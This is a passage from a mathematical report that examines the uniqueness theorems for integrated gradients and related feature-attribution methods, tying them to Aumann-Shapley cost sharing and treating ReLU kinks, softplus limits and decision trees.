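| Symmetry preservation | The path (t, t²), stretched to fit | (4/5, 16/5) |
| Single path | Shapley-Shubik | (2, 2) |
| Monotone path | Two mirror-image loops, then the diagonal | (7/3, 5/3) |
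| None | Integrated gradients | (4/3, 8/3) |

### The claim in papers from 2025 and 2026

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, still cite the original theorem as showing that integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry for every function. They add that other paths may satisfy symmetry for a particular function, and argue that their method does. Their method replaces the straight line with a path that avoids regions where the model is steep.

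Salek and Enguehard's argument also has a gap, because the path they choose may not be unique. They choose the shortest path, where length is the total amount by which the model's output rises and falls along the way. For x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output never falls on any monotone path, so every such path has the minimum length of 1. The diagonal is one such path, and (t, t²) is another, but the second gives unequal shares of 1/3 and 2/3. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that the shortest path is not unique where the model is flat, but this model is flat only at the starting point. Their method would need a rule for choosing among shortest paths to guarantee symmetry.

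The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also repeats the claim. It states that sensitivity, implementation invariance, dummy, completeness, linearity and symmetry preservation single out integrated gradients within the classes of methods that its sources consider. The serial path gives another path method that satisfies all six. The survey cites the journal version of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's paper for further characterizations, but its list omits scale invariance, the condition that repairs the theorem.

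The survey also states that *Guided Integrated Gradients* loses symmetry because its path depends on the model's gradients, but this dependence does not break symmetry by itself. When two symmetric variables have equal values, the model's slopes in them are also equal, so a rule based on those slopes can move both variables together. Whether the rule does so depends on how it handles ties.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) claims that another path preserves symmetry. It builds the path from a singular value decomposition, which writes the difference between input and baseline as a sum of simple patterns. The proof relies on the path changing in the same way as the input when the input is transformed. This works if the transformation reorders whole rows or columns of an image, but the 2017 definition concerns swapping any two pixels. Suppose an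 image has two rows of two pixels, and the changes from the baseline are 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. The two top pixels change by the same amount overall, but the largest pattern contributes about 1.17 to one and 0.72 to the other. A path that introduces this pattern first would therefore change them by different amounts along the way.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) is more careful. Its background section lists symmetry preservation only as one of several properties of integrated gradients.

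## Axiom sets that do single out integrated gradients

The repaired symmetry theorem assumes that the attribution method uses a single monotone path. Other theorems consider attribution methods of every kind and still single out the straight-line path. Sundararajan and Najmi claimed the first such result in 2020. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired it in 2023 and stated two more, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published their paper in 2025.

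### One attribution as the difference of two bills

According to Sundararajan and Najmi, integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, scale invariance and proportionality. They wanted to use Friedman and Moulin's theorem about the Aumann-Shapley method, but it covers only nondecreasing cost functions, so they proposed rewriting every attribution problem as two cost-sharing problems.

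As in the repaired theorem about path methods, we shift and reflect the coordinates, add a large enough linear function, and subtract its shares at the end. For F = x₁² − x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two functions to divide are F + x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂. The straight-line path gives them shares of (3/2, 1/2) and (1, 1), so the shares of F are (1/2, −1/2).

They used the same reduction to show that if demand monotonicity replaces proportionality, the only method left is the Shapley-Shubik method, which they call Baseline Shapley when the baseline can be any input.

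The reduction assumes only linearity and scale invariance, and these do not guarantee that the two sets of shares are possible cost shares, which cannot be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample with a single feature, the rule

A(x, x′, F) = F(x′) − F(x)

This rule returns the change in F with the wrong sign. It is linear and does not depend on units. For F(y) = y from 0 to 1, it returns −1. To write −1 as one cost share minus another, the second share must be positive, but this rule never returns a positive number for a nondecreasing cost function.

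Completeness would exclude this rule. Sundararajan and Najmi leave completeness off their list, although they describe it elsewhere as part of the framing of the problem. Taken literally, their list also allows a rule that gives every feature zero. The reduction still fails if completeness is added. Attribution along the earlier path that first goes once around the unit square is linear, scale invariant and complete, but its shares for x₁x₂² are (−2/3, 5/3).

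The proof does work with positivity. Neither of the two cost functions ever decreases, so positivity makes all their cost shares non-negative, and Friedman and Moulin's theorem then applies to each function.

Positivity also helps catch arithmetic errors. Sundararajan and Najmi report that, for the minimum of two inputs at (5, 1) with a baseline of zero, the Shapley-Shubik method gives 2.5 and −1.5. The minimum never falls as its inputs rise, so neither share can be negative. The correct shares are 1/2 each, as at (1, 3).

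### Matching the pricing axioms of 1982

Under the corrected theorem, integrated gradients is the only attribution method that satisfies linearity, scale invariance, completeness, positivity and proportionality. The theorem no longer assumes symmetry or dummy. Each of the five axioms corresponds to one of Samet and Tauman's axioms for prices.

| Pricing axiom | Attribution axiom | What changes |
|---|---|---|
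| Cost sharing | Completeness | The function need not be zero at the baseline. |
| Additivity | Linearity | Linearity adds scaling, which already follows from additivity and positivity. |
| Rescaling | Scale invariance | Coordinates can also shift and reverse direction. |
| Positivity | Positivity | "Rising" becomes "moving from baseline to input". |
| Consistency | Proportionality | Equal prices per unit become shares proportional to the coordinates. |

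The match is close enough that the 1982 theorem already proves the result for smooth functions. Suppose a method A satisfies the five attribution axioms, and take a function F with a baseline x′ and an input x that differ in every coordinate. Let uᵢ be the fraction of the distance from x′ᵢ to xᵢ that has been covered, and let H(u) be the resulting change in F from its value at x′. Then H(0) = 0, and the input x corresponds to a demand of 1 in every coordinate. By scale invariance, A gives H the same shares as F.

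Dividing A's shares by the demands gives a price for every good, and these prices satisfy the five pricing axioms. By Samet and Tauman's theorem they are the Aumann-Shapley prices, so the share of coordinate i is

∫₀¹ ∂H/∂uᵢ(t, …, t) dt = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

where the second form follows from the chain rule. This is integrated gradients. A coordinate that does not move gets zero, because proportionality makes its share a multiple of zero.

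The 1982 theorem allows decreasing cost functions, so F does not need to be split into two cost functions. The theorem also fills a small gap in Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's proof, which cites Friedman and Moulin. Friedman and Moulin assume dummy, which is not among Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's axioms. In the 1982 theorem, dummy follows from the other axioms.

The last row of the table holds only with completeness. Consistency requires the price of two interchangeable goods to equal the price of a single good produced in the combined quantity, while proportionality requires only that the two prices be equal. Suppose a rule multiplies each feature's change by its average slope over the whole box between baseline and input. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 2), it gives (8, 16), which is proportional but adds up to 24 instead of 27. The rule is also linear, positive and scale invariant, so without completeness,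 proportionality does not restrict a method to gradients on the straight line from baseline to input. Consistency does, as Samet and Tauman's Theorem A shows.

### What happens when one axiom is missing

The other axioms are needed too. For each of four axioms, the table gives a rule other than integrated gradients that satisfies the remaining axioms when that one is dropped. The examples use a zero baseline, positive inputs and the function x₁x₂² + 2x₁, which equals 6 at (1, 2).

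| Missing axiom | A rule that survives | Shares at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Integrated gradients | (3.33, 2.67) |
| Proportionality | Shapley-Shubik | (4, 2) |
| Scale invariance | The total divided in proportion to the inputs | (2, 4) |
| Completeness | Each input times its final slope | (6, 8) |
| Linearity | The same products, scaled to add up to the total | (2.57, 3.43) |

Positivity plays a smaller part here than it did in the theorem about path methods. The other four axioms already determine the shares of every polynomial, because every polynomial is a combination of powers of weighted sums with positive weights. For example,

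x₁x₂ = ½[5(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ + 2x₂)² − (2x₁ + x₂)²]

and proportionality divides each square once its terms are in common units. Positivity extends the result from polynomials to their limits. Without it, other rules for continuously differentiable functions exist only if one accepts the axiom of choice, and no explicit formula defines one. The explicit rule that added a mixed second derivative to integrated gradients fails proportionality. It can be made scale invariant by placing the derivative at the midpoint, but it then divides (x₁ + x₂)² at (1, 1) as (4, 0) instead of (2, 2).

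### Proportionality for a logistic model

Proportionality is the axiom that selects the straight-line path, so how strongly the theorem supports integrated gradients depends on whether feature attributions should satisfy it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that the axiom seems more natural in cost sharing. If investors pool money and the return depends only on the total, each dollar has an equal claim to the return, but few models depend only on the sum of their features.

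Together with scale invariance, however, the axiom requires shares proportional to each feature's contribution to the sum in every model that depends on a single weighted sum, including logistic regression. Suppose two features contribute 3 and 1, so that the logistic score rises from 0.5 to 0.982. Integrated gradients assigns them 0.362 and 0.121, a ratio of 3 to 1, while the Shapley-Shubik method assigns them 0.352 and 0.130. Proportionality seems reasonable here, and Sundararajan and Najmi find the proportional answer "a bit more principled" in their own example.

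Proportionality seems less reasonable when features have contributions of opposite sign. With contributions of 10 and −9, the sum is 1 and the score rises by 0.231. Proportionality and completeness then require shares of 2.31 and −2.08, even though the score always stays between 0 and 1. The Shapley-Shubik shares are 0.62 and −0.38. In ordinary cost sharing, no share is negative, so none can exceed the total. An analyst can avoid the problem by explaining the weighted sum instead of the score, since every method that satisfies linearity, dummy and completeness then gives shares of 10 and −9.

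Sundararajan and Najmi also favor proportionality because it leads to a smooth path, which avoids the Shapley-Shubik method's unrealistic mixtures of input and baseline. This argument concerns which inputs the model should be evaluated on, and it would apply equally to other smooth paths.

### Product managers and symmetric monotonicity

Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, gives a different characterization based on managers' incentives. A firm allocates the cost of shared facilities among its products, and each product's manager can influence how production is organized, so the accounting method affects what the manager chooses to do. Young therefore requires that a product's unit cost fall when its marginal cost falls at every level of output, and proves that the Aumann-Shapley method is the only "symmetric" method with this property.

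Charging each product its marginal cost at the final demands, scaled so that the charges add up to the total cost, fails this test. Suppose the cost is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at demands (1, 1). Both marginal costs are 2, and each product is charged 1.5. The manager of product 1 finds a saving of x₁x₂³/3, which lowers product 1's marginal cost wherever some of product 2 is made. The total cost falls from 3 to 8/3. But the final marginal costs are now 5/3 and 1, which need no scaling, so product 1's charge rises to 5/3. A manager who expected this would have a reason not to report the saving. Under the Aumann-Shapley method, the saving lowers product 1's charge from 1.5 to about 1.42.

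Lundstrom and Razaviyayn carry the idea over to attribution as symmetric monotonicity. If ∂F/∂xᵢ ≤ ∂G/∂xⱼ everywhere in the box between baseline and input, then

Aᵢ(F)/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ≤ Aⱼ(G)/(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

Here F and G may be different functions and i and j different coordinates. Each side is a coordinate's share per unit of change in that coordinate, and a coordinate that does not change gets zero. For real-analytic functions, they prove that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies this axiom along with linearity, dummy and completeness.

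The proof uses the fact that equal slopes must have equal prices, since the inequality then holds in both directions. In the earlier example, x₁x₂² at (1, 2), the slope in x₁ is x₂². The function x₂³/3 also has slope x₂², but in x₂. It does not involve x₁, so by dummy and completeness x₂ gets its whole value of 8/3, or 4/3 per unit. The price of x₁ in the original function must then be 4/3, and completeness leaves 8/3 for x₂, which matches the straight-line answer without using a path.

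Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend this to all products of powers by moving one exponent at a time from one coordinate to another. Linearity then extends the result to all polynomials. For other functions, they bound the slope between polynomials slightly above and below it, and monotonicity bounds the share in the same way.

Linearity is unnecessary, which is consistent with Young not assuming additivity. Integrating a polynomial slope g in x₁ with respect to x₁ gives a polynomial P whose slope in x₁ is g. By completeness, the total change in P and the prices of its other slopes determine the price of g. Those other slopes have a lower degree than g in the variables other than x₁, so repeating the step eventually leaves slopes that depend on x₁ alone. Their price is their average between the baseline and input values of x₁. The dummy axiom is needed only to give a zero slope a price of zero,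 and completeness already does this unless the changes in the coordinates sum to zero.

The axiom singles out integrated gradients because it compares slopes between different coordinates. If we compare slopes only within the same coordinate, it becomes ordinary monotonicity. With linearity, ordinary monotonicity implies positivity, which leaves the mixtures of monotone path methods. All of these satisfy ordinary monotonicity, because a monotone path never gives a slope negative weight. The Shapley-Shubik method is one of them, but it can charge different amounts for the same slope in different coordinates. At x₂ = 2, it charges 2 per unit for the slope x₂² when it belongs to x₁ in x₁x₂², but 4/3 per unit when it belongs to x₂ in x₂³/3.

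This comparison is appealing for products because two managers with the same schedule of marginal costs should face the same unit charge. A feature has no manager to reward, so for a model the axiom has to rest on the idea that equal sensitivity deserves equal credit. However, the slope of x₁x₂² in x₁ and the slope of x₂³/3 in x₂ are both x₂², even though the first depends on another feature's value and the second on the feature's own value. Someone who wants attributions to distinguish interactions from separate effects can reasonably reject the axiom.

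The axiom also rarely constrains a pair of trained networks directly, because it applies only when one network's slope stays below the other's throughout a box that may have thousands of dimensions. It determines their attributions only indirectly, through the polynomials used to approximate them.

### Products of powers

The third set starts by stating the answer for simple functions. For a product of powers of the changes from baseline,

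F = (x₁ − x′₁)^m₁ · … · (xₙ − x′ₙ)^mₙ

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn require coordinate i to receive a fraction mᵢ/(m₁ + … + mₙ) of the product's value. The exponent mᵢ is the number of times coordinate i appears as a factor, so each factor gets an equal part.

Integrated gradients has this property because, at time t, every change is a fraction t of its final size. Let V be the final value of the product and m the sum of the exponents. At time t the product is tᵐV, and coordinate i receives credit at the rate mᵢtᵐ⁻¹V. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives coordinate i a total credit of mᵢV/m.

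This explains the earlier split of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ into 100/101 and 1/101. Symmetric monotonicity gives the same result in one step. The slope of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ in x₂ is x₁¹⁰⁰, which is also the slope of x₁¹⁰¹/101 in x₁, so x₂ gets the same attribution per unit in the first function as x₁ gets in the second. At (2, 2) with a baseline of zero, x₁ gets the second function's whole value, 2¹⁰¹/101, because that function depends only on x₁. Both inputs equal 2, so x₂ also gets 2¹⁰¹/101, which is 1/101 of the first function's value of 2¹⁰¹.

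The rule for powers does the selecting, and another rule leads to another method. Splitting every product equally among the coordinates that appear in it gives the Shapley-Shubik method. A split in proportion to the squares of the exponents would also satisfy completeness, dummy and scale invariance. Expanding (x₁ + x₂)³ shows how proportionality chooses among these. At (1, 2) its four terms are

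1 + 6 + 12 + 8 = 27

where 6 comes from 3x₁²x₂ and 12 from 3x₁x₂². Let a be the fraction of x₁²x₂ that goes to x₁. If the rule treats the two coordinates alike, x₁ gets 1 − a of x₁x₂². Proportionality requires x₁'s share of the total to be 9, so

1 + 6a + 12(1 − a) = 9

and a = 2/3. Splitting by exponents and dividing shares in proportion to the inputs are therefore two versions of the same principle.

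Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the result from products to other functions using Taylor polynomials, which approximate F near the baseline by sums of such products. Their continuity axiom requires the shares of these polynomials to approach the shares of F as the degree grows. The wording of the theorem leaves out linearity, although their summary table includes it. Linearity is needed because scaled final slopes also split a single product in proportion to its exponents, but they divide the sum x₁x₂² + 2x₁ differently from integrated gradients.

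The continuity axiom has a larger problem. The theorem covers all real-analytic functions on the box and relies on their Taylor polynomials converging throughout it. The logistic function's Taylor series at zero converges only when the weighted sum is smaller than π in absolute value. In the earlier example, the contributions were 3 and 1, so the sum was 4. The values below are the first feature's share of the Taylor polynomial for four degrees.

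| Degree | Share of the first feature |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 1.35 |
| 7 | −1.24 |
| Logistic function itself | 0.36 |

The shares swing more and more widely, so integrated gradients violates the axiom for this model. The theorem holds for functions such as exponentials and sines, whose Taylor series converge everywhere. For other smooth functions, the axiom can instead refer to any polynomials whose values and slopes approach those of F throughout the box. Such polynomials always exist, a fact the 1982 proof used. With this change, integrated gradients is the only linear method that splits products by their exponents.

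Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the 100-to-1 split equitable. It makes sense as a measure of how the output grows when both features increase together, since x₁ accounts for 100 of the 101 factors that grow. But the two features matter equally if we measure the effect of returning one of them to its baseline, because resetting either one reduces the output to zero.

The exponents also depend on the scale on which a feature is stored, as the earlier change from x₂ to x₂² showed. The baseline matters too. Sarpong and Commey show that for x₁x₂ at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) from a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) from a baseline of (1, 0). Expanded around the second baseline, x₁x₂ is x₂ + (x₁ − 1)x₂. The second term is zero at the input, so x₂ receives the full attribution.

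### Whether the theorems assume a path

Sarpong and Commey argue that the different sets of axioms strengthen the case for integrated gradients, but that the case still depends on assumptions because "each characterization fixes the attribution class and the path in advance." The claim about the path is wrong for the three sets above. Only the theorem that combines symmetry preservation with scale invariance assumes a path method. The others cover any rule that takes an input, a baseline and a function and returns one number per feature, and the straight-line path follows from the axioms.

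The rule for powers comes closest to what Sarpong and Commey describe. It assumes no path, but it assumes the attributions that integrated gradients gives for every product of powers. Together with linearity, this determines the attributions for all polynomials without the continuity axiom. Proportionality and symmetric monotonicity assume less, so the proofs that use them have to derive each input's share of a product.

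The claim about the class is correct, but the class is less restrictive than it sounds. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn exclude methods such as DeepLift, whose results can differ between two networks that compute the same function. They also consider only real-analytic functions, or networks on which integrated gradients is defined. But their definition still includes plain gradients, which ignore the baseline, and even Shapley values based on a fixed distribution of data.

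Those last methods are excluded because they violate the axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi examine a version in which a coalition's worth is the model's average output over the data points that share its members' feature values. In one of their examples, the model is x₂², and nearly all the data are split equally between (1, 1) and (1, 2), with a very rare point at (5, 5). The average output is about 2.5, and the output at the rare point is 25. Either feature's value alone identifies the rare point, so the method divides the difference of about 22.5 equally between the two features, even though the model never uses x₁.

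## ReLU networks, decision trees and other functions without a gradient everywhere

The uniqueness theorems for integrated gradients assume smooth functions, but many networks contain ReLU units or take maximums, and a decision tree's output jumps from one value to another. For example, max(x₁, x₂) rises by 1 from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so completeness requires shares that add up to 1. But at every point (t, t) on the straight line between them, raising x₁ slightly raises the maximum by the same amount, while lowering x₁ leaves it unchanged. The partial derivative with respect to x₁ therefore does not exist at these points. The same is true of x₂, so the integrand in the integrated gradients formula is undefined along the whole path.

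### When completeness survives a kink

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed completeness for functions that are continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, meaning everywhere except on a set of size zero. Lerma and Lucas object that these conditions do not guarantee completeness even with one input. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The integral of the derivative therefore gives the input a share of 0 for a rise of 1.

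The staircase can do this because it is extremely steep in places. On some intervals of length 1/3ⁿ it rises by 1/2ⁿ, an average slope of (3/2)ⁿ, which grows without limit as n increases. Lerma and Lucas exclude such behavior by requiring the function to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that for some constant K, moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than Kd. A finite network built from smooth layers and ReLU units satisfies this condition on any bounded box.

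By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function is differentiable at almost every input, but a path can still consist entirely of points where it is not differentiable. For example, max(x₁, x₂) is non-differentiable only on the line x₁ = x₂, which has zero area, but the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on that line. Lerma and Lucas therefore also require F to be differentiable at γ(t) for almost every t. If F meets this condition and is Lipschitz, and the path γ is smooth, then the shares add up to F(x) − F(x′).

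To prove this, they treat the output along the path, F(γ(t)), as a function of t alone. It is Lipschitz because F and γ are, and a Lipschitz function of one variable equals its starting value plus the integral of its derivative. The chain rule then gives completeness, as it does for smooth functions.

The condition requires F to be differentiable, which is stronger than having partial derivatives. The median of three inputs, an example original to this report, shows the difference. At (t, t, t), moving one input up or down leaves the median at t, so all three partial derivatives exist and equal zero. From (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the formula therefore gives each input a share of zero, although the median rises from 0 to 1. A ReLU network can compute this median exactly, because the median can be written using only maximums and minimums.

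### Cost functions with kinks

Economists met the same problem earlier, because the cheapest way to meet a list of demands often changes abruptly as the demands grow. In the transportation problem of Samet and colleagues, kinks appear where the demand of some group of destinations equals the stock of some group of depots. In their two-depot example, the kinks are at x₁ + x₂ = 20 and x₂ = 20. No demand has a negative coefficient in such equations, so a straight line from zero to positive demands crosses each kink only once.

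The pricing theorem extends to all piecewise smooth cost functions with kinks at only finitely many points along the path of integration. The derivatives can be left undefined at those points, because finitely many points do not affect an integral. The uniqueness proof uses polynomials f and g such that f − F and F − g never decrease, where F is the cost function. By positivity, the price of F lies between the prices of g and f, and these two prices converge as the polynomials approximate F more closely.

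Samet and colleagues prove uniqueness separately for piecewise linear costs and for combinations of generalized transportation costs. A smaller class needs its own proof because the axioms apply to fewer functions, so other rules might also satisfy them.

Their theorem does not cover the maximum of x₁ and x₂. They describe it as a linear program that finds the smallest y that is at least x₁ and at least x₂. For example, y could be the capacity of a power line that serves day customers with demand x₁ and night customers with demand x₂. The maximum has a kink along x₁ − x₂ = 0, an equation with one negative coefficient, and the straight line from the origin to (1, 1) lies entirely on this kink.

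Haimanko covers this case with a different idea. Step slightly off the line in a random direction, measure the marginal cost there, and average over the directions. The price of good j at demands α is

Pⱼ = E[∫₀¹ dC(tα; αX; eⱼ) dt]

Here αX is the direction (α₁X₁, …, αₘXₘ), and the Xᵢ are independent draws from the Cauchy distribution, a symmetric bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The term dC(tα; αX; eⱼ) is the slope of C in good j on the side of the kink that αX points toward. Where C is smooth, the direction makes no difference, and the formula gives the ordinary Aumann-Shapley price.

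For the power line at demands (1, 1), a step in direction (X₁, X₂) makes day demand larger whenever X₁ > X₂. This happens half the time, so each good is charged 1/2. For the median at (1, 1, 1), each input is the middle one a third of the time, so the shares are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

Consistency requires that merging two interchangeable goods does not change their price. The Cauchy distribution satisfies this because, if X₁, X₂ and X are independent Cauchy variables, α₁X₁ + α₂X₂ has the same distribution as (α₁ + α₂)X. Suppose a line must carry the largest of three loads, day, evening and night, each equal to 1. Every load has a price of 1/3. If we treat the day load as two interchangeable goods of half a unit each, the price of both is still 1/3 with Cauchy variables, but it would fall to about 0.304 with normally distributed ones.

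Haimanko proves that this rule is the only one satisfying the five pricing axioms on the class of convex Lipschitz costs whose marginal costs never fall as all outputs grow in proportion, and also on the class of continuous piecewise linear costs that never decrease. Positivity is stated here as monotonicity, meaning that if F − G never decreases, every price is at least as high under F as under G.

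He calls the rule the Mertens mechanism, after a value for games with a continuum of players that Mertens introduced in *The Shapley Value in the Non Differentiable Case* (1983). Mertens's 1988 article of the same title extends the diagonal formula to majority games and to glove markets, where a product needs one item of each of several kinds.

A glove market's worth is the smallest of several quantities. Aumann and Shapley found that, for functions of this kind, limits of finite games can depend on how one divides the population. *Value on a class of non-differentiable market games* (1981) proved that the axioms nevertheless give exactly one value on the space that glove-market games generate. With equal supplies of three kinds of glove, symmetry gives each kind a third of the worth.

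It is less clear how far uniqueness extends for the Mertens value itself. *Payoffs in Nondifferentiable Perfectly Competitive TU Economies* (Haimanko, 2002) derives the value from four axioms for markets with finitely many types of trader. In those markets the value also always lies in the core, so no group of traders could do better by leaving. In his 2001 paper, Haimanko describes uniqueness beyond those markets as unknown, which is why he had to prove the pricing theorem directly.

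The Mertens value also connects kinked functions with ordinary Shapley values. *Shapley values non negatively weighted TU games* (2022) describes a rule for games whose players stand for whole populations, based on the Lovász extension, which uses minimums where Owen's multilinear extension uses products. The patent game becomes

min(x₁, x₂) + min(x₁, x₃) − min(x₁, x₂, x₃)

At (1, 1, 1) the Mertens value splits each minimum equally, which gives the Shapley value, (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). With two owners of the second kind of factory instead of one, the input is (1, 2, 1), and the patent holder receives everything because factories are no longer scarce.

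### Networks of smooth layers and ReLU units

Lundstrom and colleagues extend their theorem about mixtures of monotone paths to networks built from real-analytic layers and ReLU units. These networks can also compute maximums, because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

They first show that the box between baseline and input splits into an open region, where such a network is real-analytic, and a boundary of volume zero. The proof goes through the network layer by layer. When a layer takes the maximum of two analytic functions, the maximum is analytic at any point with a neighborhood where one function is larger throughout or the two are identical. At the remaining points, the difference of the functions is zero, but not throughout any neighborhood, and the set of such points has volume zero.

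The extension theorem assumes completeness, linearity, dummy and positivity. For smooth functions, these axioms already imply that attributions come from a mixture of monotone paths. Under the theorem, the same mixture gives the network's attributions if almost every path in it spends no time on the boundary, which means that it may cross kinks but not run along them. The proof again relies on positivity. For each coordinate, smooth functions whose slopes approach the network's from below give a lower bound on that coordinate's attribution, and smooth functions whose slopes approach from above give a matching upper bound.

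Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend their characterizations of integrated gradients in the same way. One version of symmetric monotonicity compares the effects of small finite steps instead of derivatives. They state these results for all cases where integrated gradients exists, but their definition of existence only requires partial derivatives on almost all of the line. The median meets that requirement, yet its integrated gradients attributions violate completeness, so the theorems need the stronger condition that almost none of the line lies on the boundary.

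A straight line from the baseline to the input can easily run along a kink. In an image, neighboring pixels often have exactly the same brightness. With a black baseline they stay equal along the whole line, so a ReLU unit that computes their difference with no added constant stays at its kink throughout. Common software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so two networks that compute the same maximum can produce different shares at (1, 1): (0, 1) for ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and (1, 0) for ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁.

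One might hope to avoid this by smoothing the network first. Softplus is a smooth approximation to ReLU,

s(z) = ln(1 + e^(az))/a

which approaches ReLU as a grows. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that if almost all of the straight line lies in a certain open set, the integrated gradients of the softplus network approach those of the original. The set fills the box except for a part of volume zero, and on it the original gradient exists and the softplus gradients converge to it.

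When this condition fails, the limit can depend on how the network is written. This report's own check replaces ReLU with softplus in ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. On the diagonal, x₁ − x₂ = 0, where softplus has slope 1/2 for every a, so the shares are (1/2, 1/2).

Now write the same function as ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) + x₂. The second ReLU changes nothing, because its input is never negative. But the first softplus outputs ln(2)/a instead of zero, and at that point the second has a slope of 2/3. The slope in x₁ is therefore 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/3, and the shares are (1/3, 2/3) for every a. With n nested ReLUs they are

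(1/(n + 1), n/(n + 1))

so eight redundant units leave x₁ with a tenth of the credit. Softplus limits thus violate implementation invariance on exactly the paths for which one would need them.

Haimanko's theorem offers a solution for networks whose layers are all affine or ReLU. This application is also original to this report. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the reduction to cost sharing used earlier for smooth models produces functions in Haimanko's second class. Anyone who accepts the pricing axioms for attribution must therefore use the Mertens mechanism, which depends only on the function and gives (1/2, 1/2) for the maximum however the network computes it. The argument does not cover networks that also contain curved layers.

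### Small changes in the input

The shares can still change abruptly beside the kink after we assign them on it. At (1, 1 + e), for any small e > 0, the second input is larger along the whole line, and integrated gradients gives (0, 1 + e). At (1 + e, 1) it gives (1 + e, 0). The inputs and outputs are almost identical at these two points, but the whole attribution moves from one input to the other.

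Lundstrom and colleagues use the function |x₁ − x₂| to show that integrated gradients may not be Lipschitz continuous in the input. The output is 0.005 at both (1, 1.005) and (1, 0.995), but the shares are (−1, 1.005) at the first point and (1, −0.995) at the second. The first share changes by 2 however close together the two points are, as long as they lie on opposite sides of the line x₁ = x₂.

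They also prove that this cannot happen when the gradient is Lipschitz. If the slope in xᵢ is at most M in size, the gradient has Lipschitz constant L, and the box has width wᵢ in direction i, then moving the input by d changes the share of xᵢ by at most (M + wᵢL/2)d. A softplus network satisfies this condition, but its L grows as it approaches the ReLU network, so the bound weakens. The table compares the shares of the maximum under four methods, with a = 100 for softplus.

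| Method | (1, 1.01) | (1, 1) | (1.01, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (0, 1.01) | None | (1.01, 0) |
| Mertens mechanism | (0, 1.01) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.01, 0) |
| Integrated gradients with softplus | (0.38, 0.63) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.63, 0.38) |
| Shapley-Shubik | (0.5, 0.51) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.51, 0.5) |

The Shapley-Shubik method uses only values of the function, so its shares never change much faster than the function does. Whether that makes it better depends on the purpose. For the power line, the jump in the Aumann-Shapley shares accurately reflects capacity, because with demands of 1 and 1.01, slightly reducing the smaller demand saves nothing. But it is hard to defend reversing the whole explanation of a prediction just because one pixel became 1% brighter.

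### Jumps and decision trees

Integrated gradients fails in a more basic way on decision trees. For example, a tree might output 1 when both inputs exceed 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Its output rises by 1 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0.8), but its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. Integrated gradients therefore gives both inputs an attribution of 0.

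The natural repair is to credit the jump to the input that triggers it. On the line (t, 0.8t), the first input passes 1/2 at t = 0.5 and the second at t = 0.625. The output jumps only at the second crossing, so the shares are (0, 1). Replacing the jump with a very steep ramp gives the same answer. If the tree approves loans and an applicant meets both requirements, this method gives all the credit to the one met more narrowly, although approval needed both. The Shapley-Shubik method gives (1/2, 1/2).

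At (1, 1) the inputs cross their thresholds together, so the path alone does not determine which of them caused the jump. Replacing the thresholds with ramps no longer gives a unique answer either. Suppose each input has a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 just above its threshold, and the output is the product of the two ramps. Ramps of equal width give shares of (1/2, 1/2). If the second ramp is half as wide as the first, the shares are (3/4, 1/4), however narrow both ramps become.

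Owen's theorem gives a reason to use equal widths. While the path crosses ramps of equal width, it follows the diagonal of a small cube, and on that cube the smoothed tree is the multilinear extension of the output values at the corners. The theorem then implies that each input's share of the jump is its Shapley value in the game those values define. Where several thresholds meet, the straight-line method therefore becomes a local version of the Shapley-Shubik method.

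*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) addresses functions without a gradient everywhere because lenders use them, and US lenders have to explain individual decisions. Merrill and colleagues worked at ZestFinance, a company that builds credit models. A lender may add the scores of a tree ensemble and a neural network, then convert the sum into a rank among applicants. Linearity makes it easy to explain the sum one model at a time, but the conversion to a rank is not linear. The existing tool for trees, TreeExplainer, has a method for carrying explanations over to ranks. Merrill and colleagues object that this method assumes statistically independent inputs, which real loan data almost never have.

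An example shows why the conversion matters. Let the score be x₂ plus a tree that outputs 1 when x₁ exceeds a threshold, and let a score of s have rank s²/4. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), the score rises from 0 to 2 and the rank from 0 to 1. The shares of the score are (1, 1) wherever the threshold is. For the rank, we follow the straight line and credit x₁ with the jump and x₂ with the gradual rise before and after it.

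| Threshold for x₁ | Rank just before the jump | Rank just after | Shares of the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.9 | 0.2025 | 0.9025 | (0.7, 0.3) |

A later jump starts from a higher score, where each extra point raises the rank more. The shares therefore depend on the threshold, even though this applicant clears it in either case.

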